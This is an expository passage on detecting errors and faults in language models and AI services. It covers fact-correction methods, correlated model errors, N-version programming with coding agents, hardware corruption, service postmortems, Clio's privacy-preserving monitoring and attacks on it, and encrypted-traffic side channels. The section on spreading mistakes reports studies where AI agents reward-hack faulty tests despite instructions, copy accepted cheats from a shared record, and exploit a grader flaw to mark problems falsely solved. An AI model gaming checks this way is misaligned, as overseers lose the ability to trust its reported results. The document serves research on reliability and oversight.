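Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SERC*, borrow the vocabulary of error correction more directly. They treat a language model's reply as a codeword damaged by noise and look for errors in four steps:

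1. The system splits each sentence of the reply into single facts.
2. It writes one search query per sentence and summarises the web pages it finds.
3. A language model labels each fact as supported, contradicted or not found. The labels are the "semantic syndrome".
4. The system corrects contradicted facts, deletes those it could not find, and rewrites the text.

Using one query for several facts imitates low-density parity-check codes, in which each check covers only a few symbols. The researchers tested the system on biographies and measured FactScore, the share of facts that a reference source supports. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The rough counts in the last two columns are the average score multiplied by the average number of facts.

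| Method | FactScore | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 0.60 | 23.9 | 14.3 | 9.6 |
| Model checks itself without evidence | 0.56 | 17.2 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| Same self-check, with search results | 0.73 | 17.7 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| RARR, which researches every claim | 0.80 | 23.0 | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| SERC | 0.86 | 18.5 | 15.9 | 2.7 |

SERC had the highest score and removed far more unsupported facts than it added supported ones. RARR's biographies contained more supported facts but also more mistakes. On a 14-billion-parameter model, SERC raised the score from 0.49 to 0.81 without shortening the biographies.

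The self-check made the answers worse, even though it used the same model that had written them. The search results supplied the source of truth that the self-check lacked. Unlike Hamming's syndrome, SERC's labels depend on the content of each fact. Its checker reads every fact, and an outside search company receives the queries, so neither the checker nor the result is blind.

### When a model repeats its own mistake

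Repeated answers can also provide redundancy. Semantic entropy, a widely used method, samples several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The three different dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which would be a clear warning. If it had given the same wrong date three times, the entropy would have been zero, just as for the right date.

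Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well various methods find repeated mistakes. They took each model's top-ranked answer to a question and drew 15 random samples as well. If all 16 answers had the same meaning and were wrong, they called this a self-consistent error. They then measured how well each method's scores separated wrong answers from right ones, using AUC (also called AUROC), where 0.5 again means guessing. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions called SciQ:

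| Detection method | Errors that varied between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Detector trained on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Same detector, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The fall for semantic entropy follows partly from the definition of a self-consistent error. Such errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary, so the errors often look more trustworthy than correct answers. It is more worrying that these errors persist in larger models. In two model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly and so made up a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

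*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. On GPQA, a four-option test of graduate-level science, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, instructed to reason step by step, the corresponding error rate was 28%.

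In all twelve of Ding's comparisons, questions with more agreement were still more likely to have a correct majority answer, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models, but they show how badly an operator can go wrong by treating 80% agreement as 80% confidence.

### Different models, same wrong answer

Tan and colleagues' results suggest asking a second model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

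In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for the models' size and the company that made them.

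The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, each with just three wrong options. The 9.6% figure also covers questions that the second model answered correctly, and it counts a mistake as shared only if the second model repeated it in every sample. A second model can therefore catch many errors even if its errors are far from independent of the first model's.

Gorbett and colleagues show how accuracy and correlation combine. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

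p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models misjudge 10% and 5% of false claims, independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of those claims. A correlation of 0.36 between the models' errors would raise this to 2.9%, and a correlation of 0.26 would raise it to 2.2%. These were the average correlations within and across model families, respectively, in one test that judged claims from the models' internal values. Yet choosing models from different families only reduced the measured shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal values, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than family.

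Their paired claims can expose some shared errors without an answer key, because two models that both accept "smaller" and "larger" must both be wrong about one of them. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, both models also accepted the true claim in 30–78% of the cases where both had accepted the false one in their written answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model rejected the true claim, so contradictions alone could not prove a shared error.

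Shared mistakes also limit voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

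The strongest support for relying on agreement comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), in which four models from different families answered mathematics and science questions. They were unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and on 6 of 198 GPQA problems. The paper classifies four of the six as real shared errors and traces each to a common convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting the enthalpy of a reaction per mole. On questions with a definite answer, unanimity among good, varied models can be fairly strong evidence that the answer is right, but it misses errors that come from habits the models share.

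### Forty-eight programs for one specification

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote decides each output, much as a three-bit repetition code corrects one flipped bit. The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that uses the geometry of radar points to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. On a million test inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

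Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened about 115 times.

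Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. Each program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them and can be enormous when the points lie almost in a line. Changing the tool or the language did not remove the problem. Among 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

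Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. The gain came mostly from cases where two sound programs outvoted one especially faulty program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the original average of 387.

The 131 remaining failures could be explained by 18 of the 48 programs sharing the same 419 failures. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 5,406 would then contain at least two of these programs, and in those groups the vote would fail on all 419 inputs. The average over all groups would be 5,406 × 419 / 17,296, or about 131 failures. Voting removed the isolated failures but kept the shared ones in groups where most of the programs had them.

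Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured which kinds of variety help most. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. The table shows how much of the improvement expected from independent failures a vote of three programs achieved:

| What varied | All three the same | Mixed |
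|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models made the biggest difference in Nogueira and colleagues' tests, which compared different models with repeated attempts by the same model. This is compatible with the small effect of mixing model families in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. Most of the benefit may come from using a second model, with little more from choosing one from another family.

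The benefit was modest. A single program passed every test for a problem 88% of the time on average, and a vote among five programs did so 91% of the time. The best pair of models reached 97%, slightly below the 98% the best model reached alone. An operator with one clearly better model may lose accuracy by letting weaker ones outvote it, though the weaker ones can still be used to flag possible errors.

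### Mistakes that spread

In all these experiments, the models worked separately. However, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, often read each other's work, so one agent's mistake can cause another's.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. In the basic experiment, 7% of agents working alone did so anyway.

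Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' earlier work. Of the agents who saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats in the record still cheated. The record both made cheating seem acceptable and supplied working code.

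In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid found stronger evidence of cause by showing agents an identical cheat and changing only its label. Agents copied the cheat far more often when it was labelled as accepted in the record. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

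The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a similar case in a Google DeepMind simulation, where 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick for exploiting it spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the system had wrongly marked the other 34 as solved.

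A monitor that compares the agents' answers would measure more agreement as the cheat spread. An operator who wants to use agreement as evidence therefore has to collect each agent's answer before that agent sees the others' answers, and should treat agents that share a record as only partly independent.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Correlation affects agreement and disagreement differently. Suppose that two models each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. Gorbett and colleagues' formula then gives:

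| Correlation between errors | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | Share of the first model's errors that disagreement exposes | Chance that the first model is wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 4.2% | 63% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 6.9% | 36% | 50% |

As the correlation between the models' errors rises, agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct, and the alarm misses more errors. But an alarm still means that one of the two models must be wrong, and it still raises the chance that the first model is wrong from 10% to 50%.

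*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which tests models on particular applications, gives an example from using models to translate programs during software migration. An incorrect translation had passed its checks. The researchers found it only because they tried a second model to save money, and its result differed on one piece of code. The paper also warns that two different outputs can both be valid. For open-ended work, a disagreement is a reason to look more closely but does not prove an error.

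The checker usually has to read the text. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), for example, a second model reads the first model's answer and measures how surprising the words are, without having to generate an answer of its own.

An auditor can check whether answers match without reading them if they have a fixed form, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. The computers that hold the answers can share a secret key, new for each question, and use it to turn each answer into a scrambled code. They send the auditor only the codes, which match if the answers do. If each question has one right answer, correct answers always match, so the result of the comparison also reveals nothing about their content. The method does not work for ordinary prose, because phrases with the same meaning, such as "Tuesday afternoon" and "after lunch on Tuesday", would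 produce unrelated codes.

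## Faults and private monitoring in deployed AI services

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew which outputs were wrong because they had injected the faults themselves or had an answer key. A company running a live service usually lacks this knowledge. It learns of a fault when a routine test fails or users complain, and then has to find the cause.

### Defective machines in a training fleet

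Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) cite both figures in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, which studies defective hardware from data centres instead of injected faults. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 servers that had failed its tests and 15 that had passed.

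In one of its tests, the provider does a short training run for which it already knows the correct results. The data are not private, so engineers can inspect any difference from those results in full, as they can with a quantum calibration state. But a machine can pass and develop a fault later, as some of the 15 faulty servers did. They were healthy at first and began to fail the tests only after use in training.

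Ma and colleagues trained the same model on a faulty server and a healthy one at the same time. They fixed the order of every operation, which avoided the rounding differences that force a checksum to have a threshold. Healthy servers therefore agreed exactly, and any difference had to come from defective hardware. To measure each part of the model separately, they compared that part's output on the two servers, then overwrote the faulty server's values with the correct ones before the next part began.

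Twelve of the 15 faulty servers produced wrong values in this test. On the worst server, an average of 2.9% of the values from the attention layers' forward pass were wrong. On the mildest, errors appeared in only one type of calculation, at a rate of about one in 135 trillion. The errors often came in bursts separated by long error-free periods.

When the researchers let errors accumulate while training a model from scratch, the training loss on every faulty server stayed almost identical to the healthy server's, even as the models' weights drifted apart. Most models fine-tuned on faulty servers also performed normally. On one server, though, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a reading test, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 91% for the healthy server's model and 56% for the model before fine-tuning.

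Ma and colleagues also tried checksums on the matrix products, but these did not reliably detect the real faults, whereas the checksums in Napolean and colleagues' tests had caught every injected fault. Part of the difference may be that Napolean and colleagues used exact integer arithmetic. Real defects can also affect operations that a matrix checksum does not cover. Good results with injected faults are weak evidence that a checksum will catch the faults that occur in service.

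One proposed alternative is recomputation, in which a spare group of processors would repeat one working group's share of each training step and compare the results. In a run with 100 groups, one spare would add 1% to the hardware and could check each group once every 100 steps, though a short burst of errors might fall between checks. If the order of operations is fixed, the difference between fault-free results is exactly zero for all data. The comparison result is therefore content-blind, although both groups hold the data in readable form.

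Checking too often can suppress the fault, because some defects appear only under heavy load and comparing results after each part of the model slowed the servers down. One server made very few errors over 4,000 steps with these frequent comparisons, but its results were wrong at every step when the researchers compared them only once per step. All 15 faulty servers had failed an earlier test, so the study cannot show how many defective machines pass every test and remain in use.

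### Bugs that users noticed first

A service can also degrade when its hardware works perfectly. In August and early September 2025, three software bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025):

- Some requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer prompts.
- A configuration error occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
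- A fault in the program that prepares code for Google's chips sometimes caused the most likely token to be dropped from the choices for the next word.

The routing bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic was still learning the extent of the problem on 12 September, when it added another model, Opus 3, to its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025). The developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its own evaluations had missed the degradation. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to the conversations in which the bugs had appeared.

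Engineers could have detected some of the three bugs while following those rules. A program could have compared each request's type with the configuration of the server that received it, without reading any text. For the third bug, a server could have occasionally repeated the choice of candidates with a slower, exact method and reported only whether the two lists matched. A checksum would have missed this bug because the error came after the matrix products, which were correct. The stray characters are harder to catch privately because a program has to scan the answer and allow for users who want Thai. Anthropic later added tests for unexpected characters.

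A second group of faults affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in 2026. Anthropic explained them that April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Its tests had predicted slightly worse results, so Anthropic had misjudged what users wanted rather than failed to detect a fault.

The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, so the agent kept working without access to the reasons for its earlier choices. The third change told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance.

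The model and the system that ran it worked correctly throughout, so a fingerprint or zero-knowledge proof of the kind described earlier would have passed even though the prompt was damaged. But servers cache a conversation between turns, and deleting the reasoning changed the conversation so that it no longer matched the stored copy, which caused failed cache lookups (cache misses). Anthropic thinks the extra processing explains why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A rise in cache misses could have triggered an alert without showing anyone a conversation.

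One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed her own records, which comprised 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (requests by the agent to use another program, for example to open or edit a file). InfoQ (2026) reports her finding that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files straight away. Counting reading and editing calls would reveal such a shift without access to the code or the conversation, but the counts could also change because users had brought different work. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims.

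Users found these bugs because the agent became noticeably worse at tasks they cared about. A bug that slightly raised the rate of wrong dates or invented references might produce no clear pattern of complaints, so published incidents are a biased sample of the faults that occur.

### One model from many vendors

Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and sell access to it. When users complained that some vendors' versions handled tool calls badly, Moonshot began testing vendors with its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends each one the same 4,000 requests and makes two comparisons.

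The first is whether the vendor's version calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. The score is

2 × matching calls / (vendor's calls + Moonshot's calls),

so identical decisions give 100%. Because the model chooses tokens at random, even Moonshot's service scored only about 84% on average against itself when the company repeated the test on the September 2025 version of K2. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80%. The second comparison is the share of calls whose data fit the required format. These are some of the results from November 2025:

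| Service | Tool calls made | Agreement on when to call | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | Reference | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | At least 80% | 100% |
| Together | 1,266 | At least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 51% | 84% |

The format check is content-blind because any valid call passes, regardless of its contents. Customers can run the check in their own software on data they already hold, so no outsider needs to see the call. The check would have exposed Together's malformed calls but not Groq's unusual decisions about when to make a call.

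Moonshot recommends that vendors restrict the model's choice of tokens so that it can produce only valid formats. This helps customers but removes a warning sign, because even a badly degraded model would then pass every format check.

The number of calls is also informative. Nebius's version made about half as many calls as Moonshot's on the same requests, and a monitor could have noticed this without reading any of them. Groq's total was only 18% lower than Moonshot's. By the formula, about 805 of Groq's 1,042 calls matched Moonshot's, and finding the other 237 requires comparing individual requests. Moonshot can do this without intruding on customers because it wrote the test.

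Many of the faults were mundane. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with its K2.6 model in 2026, Moonshot says that wrong settings for choosing tokens caused a significant share of the odd test scores users had reported. It then enforced the right settings on its own service, but further tests showed widespread, subtler differences between its service and other vendors'. In *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, recommends newer versions of K2's chat template, which formats a conversation as text for the model.

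Moonshot now runs six tests. The first checks only whether a vendor enforces the correct settings. Another uses competition mathematics problems with long answers, because errors from a faulty cache or from storing numbers in fewer bits may not show in short answers. All six take about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

Moonshot competes with the vendors it tests and uses its own service as the standard. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), it points to an independent evaluation by Andon Labs that also favoured its service. Moonshot has published half of its test requests so that others can repeat the work, but a dishonest vendor could recognise those requests and treat them specially.

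The table lists checks that might have caught the faults in this section, and whether they would have needed private text.

| Fault | Possible check | Private text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Defective training processor | Repeat a step elsewhere and compare | Yes, if the training data are private, but only by the machines |
| Request sent to the wrong server | Compare request type with server configuration | No |
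| Likely token dropped | Repeat the selection exactly | No, only the token scores on the server |
| Characters from the wrong script | Scan answers for unexpected characters | Yes, by a program |
| Reasoning deleted at every turn | Watch the rate of cache misses | No |
| Harmful instruction to be brief | Broad tests with known answers | No |
| Malformed tool calls | Check the format | Yes, by the customer's software |

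### Clio reads the conversations so that analysts don't have to

These checks look for faults that somebody has thought of. To find unexpected problems, a company may want to know what its users are doing. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*. It processes a sample of conversations in four steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
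2. Another program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar answers together. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A language model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A further model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

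Analysts see the summaries and the size of each group. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final summaries contained private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio is close to the opposite of a syndrome measurement, because it describes what people are talking about and leaves out single cases by design. If a fault led a service to give five people dangerous advice, those cases would be dropped at the second step. The checker reads the content of conversations and the result describes it, so privacy depends on the summaries and group sizes hiding individuals.

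Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules, with weaker privacy protection. These runs skip the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. One run revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a check confined to one conversation would have missed that the accounts were working together. Anthropic removed them after a closer investigation.

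Clio also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's automatic safety filters, which had flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful. But Clio's summaries can also raise false alarms. In the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor, and advises researchers to let the model answer that nothing is wrong.

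### Testing Clio's privacy

The same appendix describes a 2026 trial in which Anthropic gave outside researchers results from the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models, each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic staff reviewed every group's description before release.

Anthropic also gave the published results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit to try to identify users. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project whose distinctive wording remained in the summary. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes.

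Readers can sometimes infer the size of a small group even after Clio removes it. In an example from the appendix, a report on 100 conversations rates users' frustration as low in 70% and medium in 29%. The only other category is high, so one conversation must belong there, although Clio withheld that count. Anthropic does not treat this as a violation unless it reveals something about an identifiable person.

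In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio on real public conversations and added artificial medical ones as targets. An attacker who could plant conversations in the data and knew a target's age, gender and one symptom recovered the target's disease from Clio's summaries in up to 65% of cases. When the attacker named a disease, it was almost always the right one. The model that checks summaries for privacy missed major leaks.

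Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes the sampling period only after the study, and the planted conversations would have to survive random selection and human review. The target's conversation would also have to be in the sample. If a study selected one conversation in a thousand, even an otherwise perfect attack would fail 99.9% of the time.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, may learn a study's details in advance, and that malicious actors already send AI services very large numbers of conversations. The Imperial College team worked from finished results, so its audit could not test what happens when somebody plants conversations beforehand. The experiment shows that a minimum group size protects people only when the other members of the group are real and unconnected, but it does not show that the live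 system has leaked anyone's illness.

Differential privacy would give a formal privacy guarantee, and Annamalai and colleagues name one system that uses it, URANIA. Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees hard to apply to the detailed text that Clio produces.

### Sealed hardware

A company can also process conversations in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that its own staff cannot read. Jin and colleagues ran their agent and filter in this kind of environment. Allen and colleagues explain that such hardware can hide the request, the program and the answer, and release only the parts its designers chose to reveal. The hardware can also sign a record of which program ran, which is called attestation.

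Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, follows this approach. An iPhone encrypts a request so that only servers running publicly listed software can decrypt it. Apple designed the servers to delete the request after answering it and to send out only the kinds of log entries Apple specified in advance.

Such a system can still check for abuse if the checking program runs inside the sealed area. The program could refuse a dangerous request or report only a verdict, though any accurate verdict would reveal something about the conversation. Checks on timing, errors and the number of requests can continue outside the sealed area.

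The operator loses the ability to look more closely. Anthropic's staff could review the keyword accounts before removing them and discover that a filter was blocking Dungeons & Dragons players. If the text never leaves the sealed area, nobody can examine a disputed flag unless the user chooses to share the conversation. A server that deletes each request also cannot compare requests across accounts. An operator can still test its filters on public examples, but those tests reveal only the kinds of mistakes it thought to include.

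Attestation lets outsiders verify which program a company's servers run, so if the company publishes that program, they can also see what monitoring it performs. Without attestation, they have to rely on what the company discloses, such as in a privacy policy. Annamalai and colleagues chose to attack Clio because other providers had not documented their analysis systems well enough to test. The published systems are therefore weak evidence of how much monitoring takes place.

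### What encrypted traffic reveals

Several of the checks above use metadata, such as the number and timing of messages, instead of the text, but metadata can be revealing too. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much an eavesdropper could learn from metadata.

Most chatbots send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Standard web encryption hides the text of each piece but not its length, because it adds a fixed number of bytes. If it adds 50 bytes, a piece containing only "Tuesday" takes 57 bytes and one containing "Thursday" takes 58. An internet provider, or someone on the same wireless network, can record these sizes and the time between pieces.

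The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 language models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the encrypted traffic alone, then tested the classifiers on wordings not used in training.

Each classifier's score was its average precision, which is the share of flagged conversations that were about the topic, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored over 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and packet sizes alone were usually enough.

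They then estimated precision for an eavesdropper who sees 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. The last three columns show the estimate when the classifier catches 5%, 20% or 50% of the target conversations.

| Model and provider | Average precision in the test | Catching 5% | Catching 20% | Catching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
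| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The perfect scores are uncertain because the test set was small. A single false alarm among about 2,340 test questions would produce the 10.5% for GPT-4.1 mini. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce an average of 4.3 false alarms and 0.5 correct ones. A score of 100% means that the test produced no false alarms, but with so few questions the true rate could still be as high as about 13 per 10,000, which would put precision below 4%. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these projections. The direct test results are stronger evidence and leave little doubt that encrypted traffic can reveal a conversation's topic.

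Sending several tokens at once hides some of the pattern. Google's Gemini 1.5 models, which sent about 55 at a time, were among the hardest to attack. The researchers tested three defences on models that remained vulnerable:

| Defence | Average precision before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

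None of the defenses removed the leak, and the fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. Microsoft (2025) reports that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft have adopted protections. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text, and Mistral does something similar. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service too small to matter in practice. That assessment is plausible for an eavesdropper searching for a rare topic, since a modest fall in average precision can mean many more false alarms. It is less reassuring for someone the eavesdropper already suspects, because the eavesdropper can combine several of that person's conversations.

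The experiment covered one topic and single questions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by other researchers on a related leak. An attacker sent test prompts to a shared server and inferred other users' prompts from how quickly it replied, because a fast reply meant the cache already held similar text.

Cache behaviour can therefore expose both a bug like Claude Code's and a stranger's prompt. The privacy risk depends largely on how much detail the monitor records. A cache-miss rate calculated over a million requests can reveal a widespread bug but almost nothing about one person, because each request changes the rate by at most one millionth. A log of the size and timing of every packet in each conversation would contain the same evidence that McDonald and Bar Or used to identify topics.
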